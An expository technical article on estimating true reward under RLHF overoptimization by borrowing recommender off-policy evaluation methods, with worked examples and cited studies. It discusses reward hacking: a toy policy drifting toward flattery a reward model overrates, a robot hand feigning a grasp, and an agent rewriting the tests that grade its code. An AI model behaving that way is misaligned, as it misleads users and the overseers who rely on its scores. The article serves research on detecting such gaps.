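# Using Recommender Evaluation Methods to Estimate True Reward Under Proxy Optimization

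## Learned rewards, recommender systems and the gap to be measured

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then adjust it so that people find its responses useful, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will choose, and the developer tunes the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This score is a proxy for what people want. If the tuning goes far enough, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

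Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, work in much the same way. Their operators can record a click at once but rarely learn whether the person was glad of the video a week later. Researchers have therefore built tools for judging a new version of a system by more than its own score. These tools estimate the new version's value from records of an older one, simulate users, and predict long-term outcomes from short-term signals. The same tools might show how far a language model's score has drifted from what it is meant to measure. This depends on how closely the two settings match and on why the score goes wrong.

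### From comparisons to a trained policy

In PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, one person asked whether the models knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person preferred that answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this choice as its running example. A reward model turns many such choices into a function $\hat r(x,y)$ that gives a number, the learned reward, to any response $y$ to any prompt $x$. Engineers often build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single score.

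To fit it they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden worth $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Two responses of equal worth each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%. Fitting means finding the scores $\hat r$ that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every response's score leaves the fit unchanged. As Liu and colleagues stress, the data identify only relative scores, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

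The next step changes the language model. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a context; for a language model, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answering prompt $x$ with response $y$. Training looks for the policy with the highest average learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

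KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when $\pi$ puts a lot of probability on responses that $\pi_0$ rarely produced. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the penalty per nat. Developers use this penalty because their comparisons mostly cover the kinds of response that the starting policy produces, and the learned reward is least reliable elsewhere.

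The exact solution to this problem is $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}$, which multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. There are too many possible responses to compute this directly, so algorithms such as proximal policy optimization approach the solution in small steps. A cruder method, best-of-$n$ sampling, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the starting policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or only about 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$.

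Developers maximize a prediction of human choices rather than the choices themselves because training samples far more responses than people could rate during the process, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) points out. Maximizing the prediction can still improve a model substantially. The paper cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

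Some rewards come from AI judges rather than people, and rewards for code and mathematics can come from automatic checks such as unit tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these sources have the same structural weakness. A checker that grades only the final answer gives equal credit to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

### The recommender as a policy

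A typical recommender has a scoring function $s(u,i,c)$, which estimates the utility of showing item $i$ to user $u$ in context $c$. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes training this function on logged interactions and then showing each user the highest-scoring items. According to the documentation that the social network X (2026) released with its code, a transformer model predicts fifteen probabilities for each post, including that the user will like it, reply to it, dwell on it, or block its author. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. *GoalRank* (2025) uses the RLHF term "reward model" for a model that predicts the watch time or clicks that a whole list of items will get. This model is fitted by minimizing the squared error against what users did.

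YouTube switched its recommendation signals from click-through rate to watch time and session length around 2011–2012, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) quotes YouTube's engineers, who later wrote that ranking by click-through rate promotes videos that users don't finish, and that the engineers "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". Watch time has its own bias, since a long video can collect more of it than a better short one. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) mentions one correction, sorting videos by length into groups of equal size. It also describes predicting immediate responses (clicks, purchases, watch time) as the dominant approach in industry. According to *Agentic AI*, it remains unresolved whether watch time follows satisfaction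 at all or favors videos that absorb people but that they don't value afterwards.

The two settings line up as follows.

| | Language model | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Prompt and conversation so far | User, time, device, recent activity |
| Action | A complete response | An item or a ranked list |
| Logged feedback | Choices between pairs, ratings | Clicks, watch time, shares, blocks |
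| Learned reward | Reward model's score | Predicted engagement |
| Experiment | Random groups of users get different models | Random groups of users get different rankings |

In the common form, which statisticians call a contextual bandit, a context arrives, the policy picks an action, and feedback is recorded for that action alone. The logging policy is the one that produced the records, and the target policy is the one whose value we want to know.

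The two settings differ most in the number of actions. The largest platforms have catalogs of hundreds of millions of items, while a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 pieces. A popular video appears in the logs many thousands of times, so its average watch time is easy to estimate accurately, but a long response may never appear twice. This hurts any method that reweights logged outcomes by how much more likely the target policy is than the logging policy to take each action.

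On the other hand, new responses are easy to generate. A language model developer can draw thousands of responses from the target policy and score them all with the reward model before any user sees one, whereas a video site can't make new films just to see how its ranking model would score them. But the developer lacks the judgments that the reward model is trained to predict, and feedback is sparser than on a video site. Every video shown yields a watch time, even if it is zero seconds, while most chatbot responses get no rating and paid comparisons cover only a small sample.

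### Defining the gap

Let $r(x,y)$ be the true reward: the value of a response by the standard one actually cares about, which nobody fully observes. If people disagree about a response, $r$ can be their average. The true value of a policy, its learned value and the gap between them are

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)],\qquad \hat V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)],\qquad G(\pi)=\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)]$$

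A positive $G$ means that the learned reward overstates the policy's value. (In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" for single responses with the opposite sign, true minus learned.)

The gap depends on both the policy and the reward model. Training changes which responses are averaged, so the gap for the same $\hat r$ can be almost zero before training and large afterward. High accuracy on held-out comparisons between the starting policy's responses is therefore weak evidence about the trained policy's gap.

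The gap can also grow without overoptimization. Because $V=\hat V-G$, true value falls only when the gap grows by more than the learned value does. If training adds 0.3 to the learned value and 0.2 to the gap, true value still rises by 0.1. This arithmetic requires both rewards to be on the same scale, which comparisons alone don't establish. Adding a constant to every learned score would shift $G$ too, but wouldn't change the difference in $G$ between policies.

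Suppose, for example, that a model can give an accurate response, an accurate response with a lot of padding, or flattery in place of substance.

| | Accurate | Padded | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| True reward | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Learned reward | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The learned reward is nearly right about the first two responses but overrates flattery by 0.75. This error barely affects the gap under the starting policy. Flattery adds $0.02\times0.75=0.015$ to the gap and the slight underrating of accurate responses subtracts $0.60\times0.02=0.012$, leaving a total of 0.003. The learned and true rewards correlate at 0.53 across the starting policy's responses, so a developer might well judge this reward model good enough to use.

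Now train with weaker and weaker KL penalties. The exact solution gives these policies, with probabilities rounded to two decimals:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Policy (accurate, padded, flattering) | KL in nats | Learned value | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) | 0 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | (0.75, 0.19, 0.06) | 0.10 | 0.756 | 0.726 | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | (0.78, 0.08, 0.14) | 0.35 | 0.789 | 0.700 | 0.089 |
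| 0.05 | (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) | 1.44 | 0.862 | 0.504 | 0.358 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces padded responses with accurate ones. Further training shifts the policy toward flattery. At the weakest penalty, the learned value has risen from 0.715 to 0.862, while the true value has fallen from 0.712 to 0.504. If the developer recomputed the correlation between the two rewards on the trained policy's responses, it would be about −0.96.

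### Three sources of the gap

Nothing in the example explains why the learned reward for flattery is 0.95. There are three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

One is extrapolation error, in which the learned reward misjudges responses unlike those in its training data. If the comparisons pair responses from the starting policy at random, only about 4 in 100 will include a flattering one. A dataset of 300 comparisons would have about a dozen, so the reward model would have to estimate the value of flattery largely from features that flattering responses share with others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the reward model scores length itself, and optimization then makes answers much longer than is useful. The researchers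 had seen very long answers of this kind in other experiments. More comparisons, drawn from the new policy's own responses, would correct the error.

Label error means that the feedback departs from what people want, so even a perfect model of the feedback is misleading, and collecting more comparisons won't help. If the example's rewards are treated as Bradley–Terry worths, the true rewards imply that the accurate response should beat the flattering one 65% of the time, while the learned rewards imply 46%. More comparisons would move the 46% toward 65% if the gap came from extrapolation error. With label error, annotators choose the flattering response slightly more often than the accurate one, so the estimate would stay near 46% even after a million comparisons.

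Gao and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, and the people watching approved. Clicks have a similar defect. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioral signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so systems trained on them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. The remedy is a better standard of judgment, such as experts with more time or a measured outcome.

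A delayed effect is a consequence that appears only later, or that changes the person's preferences. For example, a student asks for the solution to a homework problem and gets a complete, correct one. The student is pleased and a careful annotator would approve, but the student does worse in the exam two months later because they missed the practice. This deserves a separate name from label error, even though the rating was too high, because a more careful rater would not have caught it. Detecting it requires waiting for the outcome or finding an early sign that predicts it.

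The contextual-bandit form omits delayed effects because it treats each prompt as independent of earlier ones. Recommender engineers have started to account for some of these effects. The method in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) credits a recommendation with the engagement that follows it in the same session, discounting later engagement, and subtracts points for usage patterns that predict poor long-term outcomes. Both the engagement and the usage patterns are still near-term proxies for long-term value.

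Deliberate manipulation mostly fits the same scheme. A response that exploits a blind spot in the reward model produces extrapolation error, and one that deceives the annotator produces label error. An agent that rewrites the tests that grade its code is harder to fit into the scheme, because it changes how its reward is measured.

### How the gap grows with optimization

Tracing the rise and fall of true reward requires a very large number of true labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI got them by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treating its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used most of them to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller models' scores, by either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, and recorded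 both these scores and the true reward along the way.

The learned reward kept climbing. True reward rose and then fell, and its gain $R$ over the starting policy followed simple curves in $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast true reward improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly the decline sets in. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance. It also has infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the origin. They chose the parabola from best-of-$n$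 results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it also fitted later results up to $n=60{,}000$, which they had not used to choose it.

Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$, so the decline was slower. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A language model policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same divergence.

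Gao and colleagues' finding most relevant to measurement concerns the KL penalty. True reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a penalty can't replace knowing where to stop, which requires an estimate of true value.

Random noise can't explain the decline. Suppose that the learned reward equals true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimization then selects partly for noise, and each extra unit of learned reward brings $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$ units of true reward. This gain is half a unit when the variances are equal, and it is never negative. Since the measured curves did turn down, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. As they acknowledge,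 their setup has no label error, because the large reward model's preferences are the truth by definition. It also has no delayed effects. With real people, the decline could start earlier than these curves suggest, but the experiment can't be used to estimate how much earlier.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied overoptimization in methods that tune a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance also rose and then fell with these methods.

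The 2022 curves left the role of data unclear. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, now supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. They derive it from an idealized model in which true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no policy can gain more than

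$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits on improvement. First, a policy whose initial choices don't depend on reward can raise its average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ by moving $K$ nats, however good its information. Second, the data limit which responses the policy can usefully choose. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, which explains the logarithm in the bound. Aouad and colleagues also construct policies that come within a constant factor of the bound. Based on the bound, they advise increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$,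 because a smaller $K$ forgoes some improvement and a larger one risks optimizing the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model in their proof scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. The learned and true values of any policy built on those comparisons therefore agree on average, so the expected gap is zero. In the three-response example, this model would have scored flattery close to the mean instead of at 0.95, because there was too little evidence about it. The curves from 2022 show that reward models fitted in the usual way do not have an expected gap of zero.

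Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human judge and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preference labels. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, sampled 600 responses to each, and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. For each dataset size, starting at 600 comparisons, they found the highest true reward that optimization could reach on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

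With noiseless labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. With noisy labels, about a third of which were flipped, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest reward model without noise, lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained only 80% and 57%. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well as the proposed law, and very slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The evidence that the peak grows slowly with the number of comparisons is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by only 40%.

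These experiments also used no human labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled responses without training a policy by reinforcement learning. The law describes how high the peak can be, on average over many prompts. It doesn't locate the peak for a particular training run, because nobody knows $p$ for a real collection of prompts and real reward models differ from the ideal one in the proof. To find out whether a run has already passed its peak, a developer has to estimate $V(\pi)$ for the current policy.

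## Estimating a new policy's value from logged recommendations

The most direct way to learn a new policy's value is an A/B test, which gives the new policy to a random group of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the outcomes. According to *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018), such a test usually runs for several weeks, and engineers must first bring the prototype up to production standard. If the new policy is worse, users in the test also get worse recommendations. Off-policy evaluation estimates the same value from records that the old policy has already produced.

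Suppose the starting policy in the three-response example has answered 100 prompts, and the log contains the true reward of every answer. The developer wants to estimate the value of the most heavily trained policy, which flatters about half the time and has a true value of 0.504.

### Why the logged average misleads

The average reward in the log estimates the value of the policy that produced the log. In the example, this average is about 0.712, and it does not depend on which new policy the developer wants to evaluate.

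Training on logged feedback without a correction has a similar fault. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points and a logging policy that showed worse items more often, with the 1-point item shown ten times as often as the 10-point item. Uncorrected training converges to a policy that picks each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log, so the best and worst items each end up with a probability of about 4.5%. With a correction for how often the logging policy showed each item, training converged to always picking the best item.

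### Inverse propensity scoring

The correction counts a logged reward more heavily if the new policy takes that action more often than the old one did, and less heavily if it takes it less often. Write $\pi_0$ for the logging policy, which in the example is the starting policy, and $y$ for an action, whether a response or a recommended item. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_0$ gives

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_0}[w(x,y)\,r(x,y)]$$

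The ratio $w=\pi/\pi_0$ is the importance weight. The last expression is an average over the old policy's actions, so $n$ logged records can estimate it:

$$V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r_i$$

Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring (IPS) because it divides each reward by the propensity, the probability that the logging policy took that action. The estimate is correct on average over many possible logs, but only under certain conditions.

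The developer has to know the logging probabilities, which the system ideally records as it runs. Chen and colleagues couldn't do this at YouTube, where many recommenders supply videos, some outside the team's control and some deterministic. They trained an extra output layer on their network to predict which video the combined system would show, and used its predictions as the probabilities. Mistakes in these predictions matter most for rare actions. If the true probability is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the weight doubles.

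The logging policy must also give some probability to every action that the new policy might take. IPS leaves out the reward from any action that the old policy never took, so its estimate is too low when rewards are nonnegative. A recommender that always shows its top-scoring items therefore produces a poor log, so engineers add randomness. Completely random recommendations were too risky for YouTube, so Chen and colleagues sampled mostly from the high-scoring videos. When 5% of users got such a policy and the resulting records were included in its training data, watch time in that group rose by 0.07%.

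Finally, the log must include anything that affected both the old policy's choice and the reward. Suppose that half of all users are sports fans, who get 1 point of value from a sports video, while everyone else gets none. The old recommender could tell who the fans were and showed the video to 90% of them and 10% of the others, but the log doesn't record who is a fan. An analyst would see a 50% chance of showing the video and give each showing a weight of 2. The IPS estimate for a policy that shows the video to everyone would be 0.9 points per user, when the true value is 0.5. Statisticians call this problem hidden confounding, and a larger log doesn't reduce it.

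Even when all these conditions hold, IPS estimates only the reward recorded in the log. If the log records clicks, IPS estimates clicks, so it does not correct for label errors or delayed effects.

### When a few records carry the estimate

The weights in the example are very uneven.

| | Accurate | Padded | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| New policy | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
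| Importance weight | 0.83 | 0.03 | 24.5 |

A log of 100 responses contains about two flattering ones, and these have to stand for almost half of the new policy's behavior. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are the same. In a large log from the example it is about 8% of $n$, so 100 records are worth roughly eight equally weighted ones. The measure is rough because it ignores rewards. All flattering responses here earn a low reward of 0.2, which limits the harm from having one too many or too few in the log. The standard error of IPS with 100 records is 0.070, as good as 18 responses drawn from the new policy itself.

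There is a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) that the log contains no flattery. In that case, the log has no information about nearly half of what the new policy does, and the IPS estimate is about 0.41 because IPS counts the missing responses as zero reward.

### Clipping and self-normalization

Clipping limits the influence of any single record by replacing $w$ with $\min(w,c)$ for some cap $c$. This reduces variance, but biases the estimate downward if rewards are never negative. In the example, a cap of 5 lowers the average estimate from 0.504 to 0.426 and reduces the standard error with 100 records from 0.070 to 0.032. Whether clipping helps depends on the size of the log. It cuts the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, from 0.157 to 0.107 with 20 records, but raises it from 0.070 to 0.084 with 100 records.

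Gilotte and colleagues looked for a usable cap at the advertising company Criteo, where they wanted to detect changes of about 1%. For one live test, the variance was low enough only with a cap below about 100, but they would have needed a cap above $10^{23}$ to guarantee a small enough bias. The bias arises because clipping discounts the actions that the new policy takes much more often than the old one, and a good new policy makes most of its improvement through those actions.

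A cap can still help in training. When Chen and colleagues raised their cap on weights from $e^3$ (about 20) to $e^5$ (about 148), watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that the looser cap let the policy overfit to a few logged videos that happened to get high rewards.

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

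The estimate always lies within the range of the logged rewards, whereas an IPS estimate can fall outside it. The estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and its variance is often lower than that of IPS.

The self-normalized estimate is unreliable, however, when the log contains no flattery. The remaining records are mostly accurate responses, with a weight of 0.83, and padded ones, with a weight of almost zero, so the estimate is about 0.80 when the true value is 0.504. The effective sample size rises to about 64% of the log because there are no records with a weight of 24.5 to dominate the rest. Both numbers look reassuring, but the mean raw weight shows the problem. It should be close to 1 and is about 0.52, which means that about half of the new policy's probability is on responses that the log doesn't contain. Self-normalization divides by this mean, which removes the warning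 from the result, so a developer should always check the mean weight as well.

One formula covers both estimators. Choose a baseline $\beta$ and compute

$$V_\beta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i r_i+\beta\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\Big)$$

The baseline is the reward assumed for whatever probability the log fails to represent. IPS sets it to zero, while self-normalization sets it to the average reward in the logged records, weighted by $w$. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that the estimator with the best baseline has a mean squared error at least as low as self-normalization in large samples. In the example, the best baseline is 0.195, close to the true reward for flattery, and it cuts the standard error with 100 records to 0.024. Self-normalization has a standard error of about 0.107, worse than plain IPS. In simulations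 in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalization reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others, and sometimes increased it slightly.

A better baseline doesn't fix the estimate when the log contains no flattering responses, because the developer has to estimate the baseline from that log too. The baseline would be about 0.81, and the final estimate would again be about 0.80.

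### The direct method and the doubly robust estimator

Instead of reweighting old rewards, the direct method predicts new ones. It fits a model $\hat r$ of the reward and averages its predictions over the new policy's actions:

$$V_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_y\pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y)$$

The direct method has low variance because it uses no importance weights. But its model learns mainly from actions that the old policy favored, and may be wrong about those the new policy favors. If the reward model from RLHF serves as $\hat r$, the direct method returns the learned value, 0.862 in the example, and its bias is the gap $G(\pi)$.

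Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied a combination of the two approaches to this problem. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the log to correct them:

$$V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y)+\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat\pi_0$ is the recorded or estimated probability of the logged action. The correction is IPS applied to the model's errors. To see its effect, take the average over many logs. The predictions contribute the true value plus their average error $\hat r-r$ under the new policy. The correction removes that error, but scales it by $\pi_0/\hat\pi_0$ for each action, because the log contains actions at the rate $\pi_0$ while the formula divides by $\hat\pi_0$. This leaves

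$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{DR}}]-V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\hat r-r\big)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_0}{\hat\pi_0}\Big)\Big]$$

The bias is the average product of the error in the reward predictions and the relative error in the logging probabilities, so it is zero if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, and small if both are slightly wrong. If every prediction is 0.1 too high and every logging probability is about 10% too high, the bias is about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the direct method. This calculation assumes that the analyst fits both models on data separate from the records used for the estimate.

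Dudík and colleagues compared the direct method, IPS and the doubly robust estimator on nine classification datasets. To simulate logged data, they picked a random label for each example and revealed only whether it was right. The direct method's bias ranged from 0.063 to 0.281, while the biases of IPS and the doubly robust estimator never exceeded 0.007. On a dataset of letters with 26 classes, the root mean squared errors were 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for IPS and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. The doubly robust estimator's advantage over IPS was smaller or absent on several other datasets. In a separate test on visits to a web portal, its advantage over IPS averaged 13.6%.

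Random labeling made these tests easier, because it guarantees coverage and keeps the weights moderate. The three-response example is harder. The doubly robust estimate is right on average, because the correction adds an average of $-0.358$ to the learned value of 0.862. But its standard error with 100 records is 0.257, more than three times that of IPS. The learned reward for flattery is off by 0.75, and flattery also has the largest weight, so the correction consists of a few very large adjustments. If the log contains no flattery, those adjustments are missing and the estimate is 0.87. Doubly robust estimation reduces variance when the model's errors are smaller than the rewards, but overoptimization tends to find responses where the errors are at least as large.

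Gilotte and colleagues left the doubly robust estimator out of their comparison for other reasons. Users click about one in a thousand ads displayed by Criteo, so even an accurate prediction of 0.001 explains almost none of the variation in whether an ad is clicked, and the estimator behaves much like IPS. They add that its results depend heavily on the reward model when the weights are capped. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to comparisons between pairs of responses. If either the preference model or the reference policy's probabilities are correct, its estimator converges to the true probability that people prefer the new policy's response to the reference policy's.

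### Remedies for large catalogs

With more actions, the old policy's probability for each one gets smaller, so the weights get larger. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) found that increasing the number of actions from 10 to 5,000, with the same amount of data, multiplied the mean squared error of IPS by more than 300. In the worst case, no estimator can improve on IPS by more than a constant factor without further assumptions about the rewards, and recommender researchers have made several such assumptions.

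One difficulty is that recommenders usually show a list, called a slate. There are about $6\times10^{19}$ ways to choose and order 10 items out of 100, so the new policy's slate will almost never match a logged one. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, assume that the reward of a slate is a sum of contributions from its positions, and that each contribution depends on the context, the item and the position but not on the other items. The log needs to contain only the total. If the logging policy fills the $\ell$ positions independently, the weight for a slate with items $s_1,\dots,s_\ell$ becomes

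$$w_{\text{slate}}=1+\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\left(\frac{\pi(s_j\mid x)}{\pi_0(s_j\mid x)}-1\right)$$

Each bracketed term averages zero over the log and is independent of what happens in the other positions, so it changes only its own position's contribution, from the old policy's average to the new policy's.

Suppose a slate has five positions, each with ten equally likely candidates, and the new policy always shows the same five items. IPS gives a weight of 100,000 to one slate in 100,000 and zero to the rest. The additive estimator gives weights from −4, when no item matches, to 46, when all five do, so every record contributes to the estimate. For slates of $\ell$ items from $m$ candidates, the amount of data the additive estimator needs grows roughly with $\ell m$ instead of exponentially with $\ell$.

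Additivity fails when items compete or repeat each other. Two nearly identical news videos are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Swaminathan and colleagues tried a search metric in which a good result near the top reduces the value of those below it. The additive estimator was biased, as they expected, but it still gave useful estimates for larger slates when IPS, even self-normalized, did not. They also used 22,000 records from a search engine, covering 77 queries with five results each, to estimate two measures of user satisfaction that aren't additive. The additive estimator was more accurate than IPS throughout, and beat the direct method once the log was moderately large. In this test they restricted the new policy to slates already in the log, so coverage was not a problem. Vlassis, Chandrashekar and colleagues later reduced the error further under the same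 additive assumption in *Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), using corrections similar in spirit to the baseline $\beta$.

Chen and colleagues made a different assumption at YouTube: a user interacts with at most one item in the set shown, and the expected return from an item doesn't depend on the others. If the system draws $K$ items from $\pi$ and removes duplicates, an item appears with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Training for the set then multiplies the usual importance weight by

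$$\lambda_K=K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K=16$, this factor is nearly 16 for an item the policy rarely picks, about 3.3 for one with a probability of 0.1, and below 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.3. Once an item is likely to appear somewhere in the set, training stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other items.

In live tests, ordinary importance weighting produced no significant change in watch time, although people watched 0.53% more videos. The top-$K$ version then raised watch time by 0.85%. These results show that the correction trains a better recommender, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it can predict a policy's value. To limit variance, they ignored differences between the two policies before and after the action in question. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead multiplies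 the ratios for several consecutive recommendations, which corrects for more of the difference but can produce much larger weights.

Saito and Joachims group similar actions together. They describe each action by an embedding $e$, a list of features such as a film's genre and director, and weight by how often each policy produces those features:

$$w(x,e)=\frac{p(e\mid x,\pi)}{p(e\mid x,\pi_0)}$$

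In their illustration, the new policy picks a film that the old policy never showed, so IPS has no logged data for that film to reweight. Another film has a weight of 4. The genres of these films appear in the log, and no genre has a weight above 1.5.

The embedding method requires that the action affect the reward only through the embedding, so two films with the same recorded features must be equally good for a given user. When this fails, the bias is larger if the features leave it uncertain which action was taken, if actions with the same features vary widely in reward, or if the two policies differ a lot. More detailed features reduce the bias but bring back the large weights. In one simulation with 20 features, Saito and Joachims got the lowest error by hiding four of them. In another, with 10,000 records, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.4 times that of the embedding method for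 10 actions and 12 times for 5,000 actions.

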